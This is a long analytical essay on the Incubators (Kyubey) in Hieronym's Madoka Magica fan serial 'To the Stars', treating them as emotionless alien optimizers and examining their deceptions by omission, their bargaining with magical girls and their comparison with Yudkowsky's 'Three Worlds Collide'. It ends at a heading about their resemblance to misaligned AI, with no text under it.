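# The Incubators in Hieronym's "To the Stars" as alien optimizers

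## Who are the Incubators, and what is "To the Stars"?

*To the Stars* is a long, unfinished science fiction serial that Hieronym, a pseudonymous author, began publishing online in 2011. It is set in the 25th century and continues the Japanese anime series "Puella Magi Madoka Magica". The Incubators are aliens from that series who want to postpone the end of the universe. They need energy to do this, and human emotion can supply it. They collect it by granting wishes to girls, who must then spend their lives fighting monsters. The Incubators say they feel no emotion themselves. In the anime, the bargain ruins almost every girl who accepts it. In Hieronym's story, the Incubators have kept offering it for centuries more, and humanity has organised a good part of its society around it.

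### The contract in the anime

The anime aired in Japan in twelve episodes between January and April 2011. Akiyuki Shinbo directed it and Gen Urobuchi wrote the script. At first it looks like an ordinary "magical girl" show, a genre in which a schoolgirl receives powers and, usually, a small talking animal to advise her. Shinbo planned the advertising to keep up that impression. In this show the animal is Kyubey, a white, cat-like creature that communicates by telepathy. Only magical girls and potential magical girls can see it.

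Kyubey offers such a girl a contract. She may have one wish, of any kind, and in return she must fight witches, monsters that prey on people. If she accepts, Kyubey takes her soul out of her body and places it in a soul gem, a small jewel that is also the source of her magic. Kyubey rebuilds her body, now only a shell, to survive injuries that would kill an ordinary person. The gem darkens when she uses magic and when she despairs. A defeated witch leaves behind a "grief seed", which can draw off the darkness, so she has to keep hunting witches to stay well. If her gem darkens completely, it becomes a grief seed too, and she permanently turns into a witch, which other girls then hunt.

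The Incubators are waiting for that last step because they worry about entropy. Energy spreads out and becomes less usable with every process that consumes it, until in the far future nothing can happen any more, which physicists call the heat death of the universe. Kyubey compares this to a campfire, which gives back less energy than the tree took to grow. In the anime's physics, emotion is exempt from this limit. The Incubators built a technology that turns emotion into energy but had no emotions of their own to use, so they examined countless species and settled on humans, in particular girls around the age of puberty. A girl yields the most energy when her hope collapses and her gem becomes a grief seed.

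Sayaka, a friend of the heroine Madoka, goes through the whole process. She wishes for the recovery of an injured young musician whom she loves, and Kyubey grants exactly what she asked for. Another friend then tells him she loves him before Sayaka does. By then, Sayaka has also learned what her soul gem is. She falls into a despair that nobody can bring her out of and becomes a witch.

Kyubey's offer also leaves out nearly everything the girl would want to know, including that it will remove her soul, that witches were once magical girls, and what the Incubators gain. The girls find out about their souls when one of them is separated from her gem and collapses. They find out about witches when Sayaka becomes one, and Kyubey tells Madoka about entropy only after that. Kyubey answers direct questions, and when the girls reproach it for hiding the truth, it replies that nobody asked.

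Once the facts are out, Kyubey defends the trade without embarrassment. It argues that saving the universe justifies sacrificing a few girls, and that humans will benefit too, since they will one day leave their planet to join the other species in space and would not want to inherit an exhausted cosmos. It says humans have already benefited, because the wishes of magical girls lie behind many of the great events of history, and there would be hardly any civilisation without the Incubators. Kyubey also compares the arrangement to the way people treat livestock, and suggests that people treat their animals worse than the Incubators treat humans. These arguments are not foolish, but Kyubey cannot understand why they fail to console the person it is talking to.

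Urobuchi meant it to come across this way. He compared Kyubey to the monsters of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft and told a convention audience in 2012 that "he isn't evil, it is his lack of feelings that make him scary". He wanted to bring out the moral distance between the creature and the schoolgirls, and one of his devices was a scene in which Kyubey eats its own corpse so as not to waste the energy. (Its kind share a mind, and a new body simply carries on from the dead one.)

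Two terms help describe such a creature. An *optimizer* is an agent that picks its actions by how far they advance a goal. A route planner that minimizes driving time, for example, compares the roads and picks the fastest. It picks that road even if it runs past a school as the children come out, because its goal includes nothing about children. A *utilitarian* holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally. A utilitarian doctor with five doses of a drug would treat five patients who need one dose each rather than one patient who needs all five.

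Critics of the anime have often called Kyubey a utilitarian, and the label fits how it talks about the many against the few. But a utilitarian would count Sayaka's despair as a loss, which some larger gain might outweigh, while an optimizer of energy would see it simply as the product. Kyubey argues like a utilitarian. It is harder to tell from most of the series how it would act if it could get its energy with less suffering, because the question doesn't come up until the final episode.

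### Madoka's wish and the world after it

For most of the series, Madoka puts off making a contract. Homura, a magical girl from another timeline, has relived the same month many times to save Madoka from a terrible end, and tries to keep her from making one. When Homura is defeated and about to become a witch, Madoka finally makes the contract, wishing to stop the creation of all witches, past, present and future.

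The wish rewrites the universe and removes Madoka from it as a person. She becomes a law of nature, the Law of Cycles. When a magical girl's soul gem fails, she now vanishes into a higher plane instead of becoming a witch. Only Homura remembers the old world.

After the change, the universe is still running down, the Incubators still offer contracts, and girls still give up their souls for a wish. But the girls now fight demons (some translations say "wraiths"), and a defeated demon leaves behind grief cubes. In Chapter 1 of *To the Stars*, Mami, a veteran magical girl, sets her soul gem beside four cubes after a battle, and the corruption passes out of the gem into them. She tosses the spent cubes to Kyubey, which catches them in its paws and drops them into an opening in its back.

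This changes a magical girl's value to the Incubators. Under the old system they gained the most from her ruin, but now she supplies cubes for as long as she can fight, and the supply stops when she disappears. The Incubators therefore probably have a self-interested reason to want magical girls to live long, which they did not have before, even if the Incubators themselves have not changed.

The anime's final episode comes close to confirming that nothing has. Homura describes the old world to Kyubey, which has no memory of it and treats her account as a hypothesis. Kyubey remarks that witches would be an attractive way of collecting energy. It already has a method that does not turn girls into monsters, but it responds as an optimizer would and still finds witches appealing because they would yield more energy.

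This preference drives the plot of the 2013 film "Rebellion". The Incubators have been harvesting less energy than the witch system would give them, so they seal Homura off from the Law of Cycles, hoping to force Madoka back into the physical world and bring back witches. The plan fails, and Homura seizes Madoka's powers and enslaves the Incubators, who must now bear the world's curses in Madoka's place. A scene after the credits shows Kyubey lying on the ground, dishevelled and trembling.

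The events of "Rebellion" do not happen in Hieronym's story. According to TV Tropes' *To the Stars*, a fan-written guide, the serial was well under way when the studio announced the film, and Hieronym said in advance that the film would probably not count because it was likely to contradict the story's premise, which it did. The guide also reports that "Rebellion" resembled what Hieronym had in mind for the time after the story's end, and it points to allusions in chapters 31 and 32. The exclusion matters for understanding the Incubators because the film shows them trying to overturn the new arrangement soon after it begins, while Hieronym's premise requires the arrangement to hold for centuries.

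### Hieronym's serial

Hieronym posted the first chapter on 24 September 2011, five months after the anime ended, according to *To the Stars (PMMM story)* on Fanlore, a wiki on the history of fan writing. The story appears on two large fan fiction sites, FanFiction.net and Archive of Our Own. Kim Morrissy of Anime News Network, whom Fanlore quotes, put it at 806,316 words in July 2021, when the latest update was a month old, and a reader later estimated about 850,000. The first 100,000 words cover a single day. These counts are now several years old, and a note on Archive of Our Own that the story "is very long and updates slowly" is a safer guide to its pace. It is unclear whether Hieronym added chapters in 2025 or 2026.

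By the time the story opens, humanity has settled other planets, as Kyubey said it would. People on Earth do not age, machines make most of what they need, and work is voluntary. The world government, Governance, consists of AIs and augmented humans. It plans the economy, limits virtual reality and private space travel, and watches its citizens closely. According to TV Tropes, human engineers can build human moral values into an AI and verify that they are there, so people trust the AIs as fellow citizens. By contrast, nobody built the Incubators or verified their values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has credited Hieronym's Governance as an influence on the competent government of dath ilan, his fictional world.

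The prosperity is under strain because humanity has been at war for twenty years with aliens whom humans call Cephalopods. The aliens attacked without warning or any reason that humans can discover, and their technology is well ahead of humanity's. Magical girls had lived in secret until the invasion forced them into the open, and they joined the fighting with decisive effect. By chapter 1 the law requires every new magical girl to serve thirty years in the military, and she can enter combat at thirteen. The Incubators had promised humans the stars without mentioning that other aliens were there, and they withhold important facts in the anime too.

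Mami and Kyouko both die in the anime's original timeline, but in the one created by Madoka's wish they have survived for over four hundred years and still look like teenagers. Mami is a field marshal and a celebrity. She travels with Kyubey on her shoulder, and they talk like old acquaintances, though Kyubey sometimes reminds her that it cannot understand what she feels. Kyouko leads the Cult of Hope, a religion whose members believe that a Goddess receives magical girls when they vanish. Yuma, who comes from one of the anime's spin-off comics, looks after the magical girls' interests inside the government.

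All three hold high positions in the Mahou Shoujo Youkai, or MSY. Magical girls founded the organisation to look after one another, and it now also deals with the Incubators on their behalf. Its first great achievement was making demon hunting systematic. As a result, according to Chapter 12 of *To the Stars*, death rates collapsed and a permanent shortage of grief cubes became a permanent surplus. Some members call the MSY "the Union", a nickname Mami dislikes because it makes the Incubators sound like their employers.

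Homura, the fourth, pushed for most of those reforms. She also inspired Kyouko's religion, because she never stopped telling people about a Goddess nobody else remembered. The anime shows that she was right. Mami does not believe her, and Kyubey calls her beliefs delusions, though it grants that a belief in only one mind "can still be true". Twenty years before the story begins, Homura helped save the human colony at Epsilon Eridani with powers nobody could explain, and a week later she disappeared.

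The fifth is Ryouko Shizuki, a fourteen-year-old who is bored on Earth and wants to see space. Her contract, at the end of chapter 1, repeats the anime's opening situation with some roles changed. This time humans do much of the concealing. Teachers can be dismissed for telling pupils of recruitment age more about the Incubators than the curriculum contains, and the government restricts the rest. Ryouko has looked it up anyway. She knows that the contract removes a girl's soul and that a girl's emotional state is linked to the corruption of her gem, but she still envies magical girls.

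Kyubey has already noticed Ryouko, and tells Mami that the girl will need little persuasion. That afternoon demons attack Ryouko and a friend, and Mami arrives barely in time to rescue them. Kyubey appears soon afterwards and makes its offer while Ryouko is still shaken. She wants to talk to her family, but Kyubey tells her that doing so would almost certainly taint the wish, and that the offer will not come again. Mami, who has recruited girls herself and hates doing it, turns away to watch the fighting below. Ryouko wishes to leave Earth, go where no one has gone before, and find her place in the universe. Kyubey tells her, "Your soul has successfully reduced entropy," and she then begins to feel pain.

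## What do the story's Incubators want, and how do they think?

Kyubey tells Ryouko that her soul "has successfully reduced entropy" before she has fought any demons or handed over any grief cubes, so the wish alone has already done something for the Incubators. Taken literally, Kyubey's statement means that the wish did something physics forbids.

### The goal and the entropy gap

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction explains entropy as a measure of the energy that every real machine loses and, more broadly, of disorder. Lowering it in one place is easy. A refrigerator lowers the entropy of a bottle of milk but raises the entropy of the kitchen by more, so the total still goes up. Kyubey's remark is worth making only if Ryouko's wish lowered the total.

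It is less clear how much the Incubators hope to achieve. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Puella Magi Madoka Magica* entry, which is about the anime, describes a quest to halt entropy. Puella Magi Wiki's *Thermodynamics*, a fan-written article on the lecture Kyubey gives in the anime's ninth episode, describes only postponing the end. Suppose that ordinary processes across the universe produce entropy at a rate P and magic removes it at a rate R, so that the total grows at P − R. An R between zero and P postpones the heat death, an R equal to P prevents it, and a larger R would lower total entropy.

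R is presumably much smaller than P, since the girls of one species have to make up for all the stars. If so, the Incubators never have enough, because another contract always gains them a little more time. This fits their behaviour in chapter 1 of *To the Stars*, where Homura's reforms produced a surplus of grief cubes and the Incubators consumed the unused ones too.

Humans in the story call this subject "the entropy gap". The term comes up in chapter 14 of *To the Stars*, when Yuma briefs Mami and Kyouko on Joanne Valentin, a research institute director who seems, from Ryouko's recordings, to have been near the scene of the demon attack. Valentin had worked as a chemist for about a century without much distinction. A few years into the war she switched to physics, joined the team that designed the first starship forcefields, and then began writing about entropy, the heat death and magical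 girls. Yuma sums up these writings as "the entropy gap, basically", and adds that Valentin was the first outsider to realise what it implied, since the MSY doesn't really talk about it.

Yuma doesn't define the term, because her listeners know it. It most likely means the difference between the entropy that ordinary physics predicts and the smaller amount that exists once magic is included. That would explain the dates, since magical girls were a secret until the invasion and a physicist outside the MSY had no reason to put them in her equations. The gap could also be a shortfall between what magical girls supply and what the universe needs. Both are guesses, but either way, Valentin's work means that humans no longer have to rely on the Incubators to tell them what the contracts are for.

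### Kyubey and Mami

Two long conversations between Mami and Kyubey in chapter 1 show a good deal about how Kyubey thinks. In the first, they are passing Ryouko's school, where Kyubey has found a promising girl whom it expects to recruit without Mami's help. Mami admits she is relieved. Kyubey calls this "a feeling I cannot understand", but tells her she should be satisfied, since others are doing the work for her. When she says it is silly to feel better for that reason, Kyubey declines to comment, except to say that she will be "blameless" in this case, because the girl will contract quite happily without her. Mami doesn't feel any better, and stops Kyubey before it can say again that it doesn't understand.

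Kyubey is working from a reasonable theory of guilt. People feel guilty about what they cause, and Mami will not cause this contract, so she has nothing to feel guilty about. The theory even explains her relief, but it leaves out that Mami is sorry for the girl, whoever recruits her. Later that day, Mami tells Ryouko that a magical girl's life is "a terrible one". Kyubey can work out who is to blame for an event but cannot see what was bad about it. Its prediction that Mami will not cause the contract also fails. By evening, Mami herself asks Ryouko whether she would like to be a magical girl and warns her that the offer may come only once.

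Yet the Incubators know a great deal about feelings. Kyubey tells Ryouko that she has reached "the threshold" for a contract and may wish for anything her soul truly desires. It can apparently detect how strongly a girl wants something, and it claims to know what would spoil that desire. Humans have never worked out the rule for who qualifies. They have noticed that every girl who contracts has some deep, personal desire, but plenty of girls with such a desire never see an Incubator.

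The Incubators also take an interest in charm. In chapter 14, Yuma shows her friends a new version of the Incubator doll that children receive. She says the Incubators were "surprisingly interested" in its development, and insists that it has to be cute because these things affect recruitment. The Incubators could know what appeals to children without finding it appealing themselves.

Kyubey's manner makes it easy to forget this. When Mami asks for the twelfth time what became of Homura, it gives a mental sigh, which the narration lists among its "misleadingly human" mannerisms. It sounds almost worried after she swings it across the city on her ribbons. When she points out that it can't be killed, it answers that bodies "do not come cheap", a concern that doesn't require feelings. The narration stays close to Mami in these scenes and never shows whether Kyubey feels anything when it sighs.

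Kyubey can be more open-minded than Mami on questions of fact. During the second conversation it calls Homura's belief in a goddess a delusion, and Mami objects to the word, although she privately thinks it accurate. Kyubey explains that a delusion is, among other things, a belief that no other sentient being shares, and that such a belief can still be true. Astonished, Mami asks whether it thinks Homura and Kyouko might be right. Kyubey calls that "extremely improbable", but alludes to what must be Sherlock Holmes's rule about the impossible and the improbable, and adds that they are, after all, dealing with magical girls.

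That last remark is well reasoned. Homura did things that should have been far beyond her power and then disappeared in a way the Incubators had never seen, so Kyubey has grounds to distrust its usual estimates of her. Mami has attributed the same events to the power of Homura's soul without looking for a further explanation. Kyubey's definition is a little careless, though. By this time Kyouko and her followers share Homura's belief, which by Kyubey's own test should count against calling it a delusion.

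The conversation ends when they sense demons nearby. Kyubey objects that going in alone would be against regulations and that people rarely enter that industrial area. Mami goes anyway and finds Ryouko and her friend Simona surrounded. Kyubey later apologises, saying it was wrong to criticise her and that Ryouko would be dead if Mami had listened.

Kyubey concedes the point more cleanly than most people would, but it concedes more than it needs to. The area was usually empty, and Mami's friends come to suspect that someone used supersaturated grief cubes to set the demons on Ryouko. Unless Kyubey knew about that, its objection was reasonable, even though it turned out badly. Kyubey may judge advice by its results. Or it may have learned that humans expect an apology at such moments, and it has no pride to stop it from giving one.

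### The collective and the Thinkers

A much later chapter has a passage about a group of aliens called "the collective". Readers quote from it in *To the Stars (Puella Magi Madoka Magica)*, a discussion thread on the Sufficient Velocity forum. The collective considered noninterference "the highest of values, save for only one: survival", and survival had come into question. The passage also covers how intelligent species develop and an "exception" that the collective seems to be looking for. The readers disagree about who the collective is and what the exception might be.

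One reader suspects that the collective is another species, which found the Incubators and put them to use. On this theory, evolution normally ties a creature's basic needs to its higher-level objectives, as it did in humans. The Incubators would be the exception, because they learned to think without involving their emotions. But the same reader points out that if emotional thinking is so common, it is hard to explain why the Incubators found emotions only in humans.

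Another reader replies that the collective is the Incubators' own species and that humanity is the exception. An intelligent species typically throws its emotions away and so gains "the capacity to explicitly reason about its needs and wants". Humans became intelligent but kept their emotions, which makes magic possible. The threat to the collective's survival is the heat death of the universe.

The reply is more convincing because it doesn't require an extra species and agrees with Kyubey's account in the anime of a long search that ended with humans. *Three Fables of Magical Girls and Longtermism*, an essay on the anime, mentions that a few Incubators do feel emotion and that the rest consider them mentally ill. This also supports the reply, since we would expect occasional cases like that in a species that had lost its emotions, although they could equally be random defects. The theory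 of an older species remains possible because the quoted lines don't name the collective.

The answer affects what the Incubators want. If another species put them to work, saving energy is their assignment. If they are the collective, they want to survive, and energy matters to them much as food does to humans. They would then prefer to leave other species alone, and would be meddling with humanity only out of need. This might be why they never mentioned the Cephalopods, the aliens now at war with humanity, but they could also have kept quiet because it suited them.

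The readers' other example of an unemotional species is the Thinkers, whom Ryouko meets in another galaxy. Thinkers reason from preference specifications, or "pref-specs", which state explicitly what a mind wants and which that mind can examine. Humans have no such specifications, so a woman who has decided to give up smoking may still crave a cigarette, and she can't look up the craving and delete it. A Thinker could presumably find the conflict between the two preferences and work out what to do about it. Nobody in the thread connects the Thinkers with the Cephalopods, and the way Thinkers reason doesn't explain why the Cephalopods attacked.

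The readers use the term "preference specification" for the Thinkers, and applying it to the Incubators is a guess. Still, Kyubey often talks as if it had one. It can state its purpose in a sentence and never seems torn about it. The two species make very different impressions. One reader was charmed by the Thinkers' children, who are as honest and blunt as human children, and another was pleased that Ryouko had found something of a counterpart among them. If the Thinkers lack emotions, being emotionless cannot be all that makes Kyubey sinister. Kyubey also needs something that humans have, and gets it by putting girls in danger.

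Some readers wonder whether a Thinker called Perspective-pursuer might gain emotions through her contact with Ryouko and become a magical girl. One objects that she would have no demons to hunt if she were the only Thinker in the region with emotions. Another thinks Ryouko should tell her to get in touch at once if an Incubator brings up a contract.

### Are the Incubators utilitarians?

*Three Fables of Magical Girls and Longtermism*, which describes itself as whimsical, introduces the anime's Kyubey as a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to how present actions affect the far future, and calls Kyubey "peak utilitarianism". A footnote cautions that humans appear to be the only species with feelings, so the universe Kyubey is saving may be full of beings who feel nothing, and that whether such a universe is worth saving depends on the kind of utilitarian one is.

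The problem is worse than the footnote suggests. For a utilitarian who adds up happiness, emotionless civilisations add nothing to the total, however long they last. A negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, would object to neither an emotionless universe nor a dead one, and would see the girls' misery as a harm with no benefit to offset it. On both views, only the effects on creatures with feelings count, which excludes the aliens Kyubey is supposedly saving.

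Preference utilitarians avoid this difficulty because they count how far beings get what they want, whatever those beings feel, and an emotionless alien can want to go on existing. Kyubey could argue that such aliens vastly outnumber magical girls. This is probably the best case for the label. But a preference utilitarian must also count what the girls want, even when the aliens' preferences outweigh theirs, and chapter 1 shows little sign of Kyubey doing so. It agreed that each of Homura's reforms was "probably a good idea", and the reforms saved many lives, but they also produced the surplus of grief cubes. It apologised for advice that would have left Ryouko to die, but it had already identified her as a powerful recruit.

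When Ryouko asks to talk to her family, her interests conflict with the Incubators', and Kyubey speaks only of the risk to the contract. Later, when Mami asks why no team is near the demons, she is thinking of the people who may be under attack. Kyubey replies that "harvesting resources have been stretched rather thin recently", and by resources it means magical girls. Kyubey may just be using the logistics staff's term, but it is an odd one to use to a magical girl if Kyubey gives any weight to her welfare.

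The Mary Sue article *Psychopathy, Feminism, and Narrative Agency in Madoka Magica* goes further and argues that the anime's Incubators are selfish and that protecting the universe is a "ruse". Its evidence is that they repeatedly stand by while Madoka becomes a witch and destroys the world. This is good evidence that they don't care about the Earth, but weaker evidence that they don't care about entropy, since Madoka's fall may have yielded more energy than the rest of humanity ever would. If the collective in Hieronym's story is the Incubators' own species, they can be selfish and still sincerely want to prevent the heat death of the universe, because they have to live in it too.

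## How do humans in the story bargain with the Incubators, and why do the agreements last?

### Ryouko's contract

Ryouko agrees to her contract within minutes of nearly dying. In chapter 1 of *To the Stars*, an implant floods her brain with drugs to keep her calm during the demon attack. When it switches off, she feels all the fear she had missed at once and almost vomits. She is still unsteady when Mami asks whether she would like to be a magical girl. Kyubey then appears, waits for a rescue team to start cutting down the demons below, and tells her, "That could be you."

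Most of what Kyubey tells Ryouko seems accurate. She does have potential, and it does grant her wish. But it doesn't mention that it will remove her soul, that this will hurt more than anything she can imagine, or that she will have to join the military. She already knew all of this except the pain, but a less curious girl could have accepted the same offer without knowing that she was giving up her soul.

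Ryouko can check the warning that talking to her family would spoil the wish only by talking to them, which would lose her the offer if the warning is true. Mami won't stop her, and says only that there is "a strong chance" the offer won't be repeated. Kyubey leaves less room for doubt, and adds that even the presence of Ryouko's friend Simona has put the contract at risk.

There is some reason to doubt the deadline. That morning, Kyubey told Mami that it could send another Incubator to recruit the girl if necessary, and it didn't seem to be in any hurry. But Kyubey doesn't say she has "reached the threshold" until after the attack, and a girl who reaches it in shock might fall below it again after a night's sleep. In that case the warning is true, but only because she might change her mind.

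Ryouko's parents would certainly have tried to stop her from contracting, but Kyubey's warning kept her away from them. In chapter 14 of *To the Stars*, her mother admits that they had deliberately kept the household short of money for years because, except among the truly poor, girls from richer families are more likely to contract. They were saving the rest to give to Ryouko once she was too old to recruit.

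### How the magical girls organised

Magical girls did better as a group, though they gained more by changing their own habits than by winning concessions from the Incubators. Chapter 1 explains that when the MSY was new and still secret, Homura made its members report every battle and how many grief cubes they had collected and used. She then used the figures to argue for new territories, teams and tactics. Many members resented this, and Mami, Kyouko and Yuma spent years calming them down over tea. The members finally accepted the changes when they noticed that they no longer heard about deaths on other teams.

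The MSY also set up a shared pool of grief cubes, so a girl who has a bad week can live on what other girls have collected. After the rescue in chapter 1 of *To the Stars*, Mami throws her spare cubes into a passing drone. In chapter 12, a small robot brings Ryouko three empty cubes, which is more than she needs, and settles on her desk to look after them and take away any she fills.

According to the same chapter, the extra cubes came from better-organized hunting. Before the MSY, teams struggled to collect even a fraction of the cubes available in their city. The MSY sends patrols to each area in proportion to how often demons have appeared there, adjusting for factors such as the day of the week and visits by dignitaries. On her first large hunt, Ryouko teleports four entranced bystanders to safety in forty seconds before the others attack in force. She finds it easy, but Patricia, a scientist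 on the same patrol, asks her to imagine doing it in a team of three, back when even clairvoyants and telepaths had to fight at close quarters. The work is still dangerous, and later that day a sniper loses an eye and half an arm, but Ryouko pulls her out.

An economics journal quoted at the start of the chapter calls all this a triumph of capitalist thought. That description might fit the patrol schedules, but a common pool from which members draw what they need sounds more like a cooperative.

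The Incubators accepted these changes and consumed the surplus. They also accept advice on human affairs from a major division of the MSY, according to TV Tropes' *To the Stars* guide. The guide describes Incubators as "still not allowed to lie to potential magical girls", but it doesn't cite a chapter for either point or identify who made the rule. The word "still" suggests that the rule is old, and Kyubey already preferred omissions to lies in the anime, so the MSY may not be responsible for it.

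### Why their interests fit

A toy calculation, which is an illustration and not something from the story, can show why the Incubators went along with the reforms. Suppose that a living magical girl yields an amount of energy *e* each year and could live for *T* more years, and that her fall into despair would yield *W* at once. Suppose also that the Incubators must choose between the two, so that a girl they keep well never falls. Keeping her alive pays when

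*eT* > *W*.

Suppose a magical girl yields 1 unit of energy for each year she lives (*e*) and 1,000 units if she becomes a witch (*W*). A girl who would survive for three years is then worth 3 alive and 1,000 as a witch. Even a girl who would live for four hundred years, as Mami has, is worth more as a witch. After Madoka's wish replaces witches with grief cubes, a girl who falls vanishes, so *W* is zero and every extra year of her life is a gain. An Incubator that cares only about energy would therefore let her fall before the wish and help her survive after it.

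If a girl was going to fall sooner or later, the Incubators of the old world could have waited and collected both amounts instead of choosing between them. But waiting was risky, because a girl who died fighting, as Mami does in the anime, never became a witch.

Longer-lived magical girls also bring the Incubators new recruits. According to the MSY history that opens Chapter 14, once magical girls lived long enough to have children, a startling number began turning up with their own newly contracted daughters. The personality traits that lead to a contract run in families. Some of these families became political dynasties, known as Matriarchies, that produce new magical girls in every generation. Ryouko is descended from Kuroi Kana, a 462-year-old founder of the MSY who comes to Ryouko's farewell party. If Kana had died young, as most magical girls once did, the Incubators would probably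 not have had Ryouko to contract.

The calculation leaves out the energy that the Incubators seem to gain from the wish itself, which they get as soon as a girl contracts, whatever happens to her afterwards. Before the contract, they want her to say yes, and they have a reason to look after her only once she has. This may be why Kyubey can be so helpful to Mami and so pushy with Ryouko. It also means that the MSY bargains for girls who have already contracted. Those who haven't are not members, and some members, including Mami, recruit them.

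The calculation doesn't protect anyone else either. TV Tropes describes a plan devised by humans, a faction of magical girls, to put themselves at the top of a caste society. A minority at the bottom would be made to suffer in order to produce demons. More demons would mean more grief cubes, and nothing in the calculation would make the Incubators object.

### What the Incubators keep to themselves

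The Incubators' silence about the Cephalopods is hard to reconcile with the calculation, since they need living humans to supply grief cubes. They may have expected magical girls to win any war, or not expected the aliens to attack. Whatever the reason, they shared humans' interest in keeping humans alive but still didn't tell them what may have been the most important fact they knew.

The Incubators have never explained what gives a girl potential. Humans have found that family and income both matter, although they conceal the family connection from the general public, but neither is enough to predict whom the Incubators will approach. Ryouko's parents acted on what they knew about income throughout her childhood, and it didn't work. As long as only the Incubators know the full rule, humans can't reliably prevent contracts or mass-produce magical girls.

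According to TV Tropes, a cult called the Ordo Illustrata Magii tried to produce magical girls in large numbers. It was formed shortly after the war began, mostly by grieving relatives of magical girls who had died in it, and it raised enough money to found its own colony. The settlers reached a planet called X-25, though everyone assumed that the aliens had destroyed their ships, which had disappeared near the front lines. On X-25 the settlers did horrifying things in their attempt to create magical girls, and they got a single contract in about twenty years.

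One entry in the guide gives the girl's wish as "End the Horror", and another says she wished for rescue. The colony then began sending a distress signal that included its name, and Governance invaded. According to the guide, Kyubey had arranged this by passing over the cult's other candidates until it found a girl who would make the right wish.

Kyubey gave up contracts to do this, so it must have expected to gain more in some other way. Perhaps girls produced under such conditions wouldn't have lived long or supplied much, or perhaps the MSY would have been furious to discover that the Incubators were supplying the cult. Kyubey may also have disliked what the cult was doing, but the guide gives no sign of that, and the other explanations work without it.

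The outcome was good for nearly everyone except the cult, but the method is worrying. Kyubey chose the girl for what she sincerely wanted, so both of them got what they wanted without Kyubey having to lie to her or talk her into anything. A rule against lying to recruits doesn't limit this kind of influence. Kyubey could presumably use it in other cases, and a girl would have no way of knowing why it had come to her.

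### Can anyone rely on Kyubey's word?

In a later chapter, Ryouko asks Kyubey whether it can read her mind, and it answers, "No, I wasn't reading your mind." Not all readers in the Sufficient Velocity thread *To the Stars (Puella Magi Madoka Magica)* are convinced. One jokes that Kyubey was *writing* to her mind, in which case the denial would still be literally true.

Another reader has a more general theory: the Incubators seem never to lie, so nobody doubts them when they do. This makes sense as a strategy. People learn to check what a frequent liar says, so each lie gains little. Someone with centuries of honesty behind them could gain a great deal from one lie, but would lose that reputation if anyone found out. The Incubators should therefore save their lies for claims that matter and that nobody can check. Kyubey's warning to Ryouko about her family fits that description very well.

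No amount of honesty could count against the theory, since it predicts a long honest record. The same reader doesn't apply it very far, and ends up thinking that the dream behind Ryouko's question was a genuine vision, which Kyubey was investigating because it had recently seen more such visions. Still, the rule that TV Tropes reports gives the theory some support, since there would be little point in forbidding the Incubators to lie if they were incapable of it.

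The magical girls have had four hundred years to get used to dealing with the Incubators, and they tend to ask direct questions. When Mami asks Kyubey yet again what happened to Homura, she explains that it "might have new information this time". She apparently doesn't count on it to tell her without being asked.

### Human secrets and missing cubes

By the time of the story, humans hide at least as much from recruits as the Incubators do. Chapter 1 opens with guidelines that hold teachers to the curriculum. Under them, pupils must receive some basic instruction about wishes, but this must be balanced against the greater good. "Silence is your responsibility as a citizen," they read, and the silence lasts until pupils are past recruitment age, usually twenty. The government also keeps quiet about how many girls die on their first combat assignment, and it is illegal for parents to discourage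 their daughters from contracting.

The government does this because it needs magical girls as much as the Incubators do. A military text in chapter 12 describes magical girls as the reason humanity can compete with the enemy aliens. So when a girl is recruited, the two parties that know the most both want her to say yes.

The secrecy continues after a girl has joined. The military grows spare bodies for magical girls at the front, and in chapter 14 Ryouko is disgusted to learn that one is growing for her. Her mother, a biologist, explains that most girls don't find out until they wake up in a tank, and that the staff often tell them it is only a regeneration tank. The psychologists fear that girls who knew their bodies were replaceable would suffer for it or take foolish risks. The staff's story may be kinder than Kyubey's silence, but it is an outright lie, and the Incubators' rule would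 not allow them to tell a recruit such a lie.

When grief cubes go missing, the leaders of the MSY suspect other humans. In chapter 1, Kyouko tells Mami that an audit found squads at the front sometimes receive far too few cubes, apparently at random and never twice, and that girls are dying because of it. Wounded girls who should have recovered have also disappeared after leaving the front. The MSY had handed part of its cube supply to the government as an emergency measure, and some members never trusted the arrangement. Mami first suspects the government of favouritism, then a computer error. Kyouko wonders whether someone is practising "efficient resource allocation" and says furiously, "This was not in the agreement," meaning the agreement with the government.

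By chapter 14 they know only that the records show full deliveries where the squads report shortages. Nobody suggests that the Incubators might have taken the cubes, although no one else consumes them. One possible reason, based on the toy calculation, is that the Incubators would lose in the long run by taking them, because a girl who dies for lack of a cube stops supplying new ones.

At the same meeting, Yuma raises the possibility that someone set the demons on Ryouko to make her contract, which would have suited the Incubators. Mami rejects this because the attack nearly killed the girl and nobody could have known that Mami would be close by. Yuma agrees, and adds that Kyubey had told her, when she asked, that Ryouko was likely to contract anyway. This relies on the word of a suspect, but Mami had heard Kyubey say much the same thing before the attack. Kyubey also tried to talk Mami out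 of going to the rescue, which would have been odd if it had staged the danger to win a recruit.

### "Three Worlds Collide"

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella "Three Worlds Collide" (2009), humans also meet aliens with very different values, but the negotiations fail. A human starship encounters the Babyeaters, who eat most of their children while the children are fully conscious, and consider this the essence of goodness. The humans are horrified and discuss stopping them by force. Then a third species arrives, the Super Happy People, who are much more powerful than either and feel about human pain roughly as the humans feel about the eaten children. They propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat their young before they become conscious, humans would no longer suffer pain or embarrassment, and the Super Happy People would take on some of the others' values in return.

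By most ordinary standards, the Super Happy People are nicer than the Incubators. They care about others' suffering, are open about their plans, and are willing to change themselves. But no trade would satisfy them and leave humans as they are, because they object to how humans live. In one of the story's two endings, humanity accepts the change. In the other, the crew blows up a star to cut the route to the rest of human space, killing everyone in the system who can't escape in time.

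Hieronym's humans can make a lasting deal because the Incubators want something from them and don't want to improve them. Kyubey doesn't mind whether Mami is happy, as long as she can go on supplying cubes. The Incubators also need a girl's agreement, because a contract requires a wish that she truly desires, though they are not very particular about how they get her to agree. The Super Happy People, by contrast, can carry out their plan whether or not anyone agrees.

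Each arrangement also has a different weak point. If the Incubators found a better source of energy, they would lose interest in keeping magical girls alive and might leave humanity alone. They would be more dangerous if the better source were humans again, as it is in "Rebellion". The Super Happy People don't need humanity, so finding a substitute would not make them leave.

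## How far do the Incubators resemble a misaligned AI?

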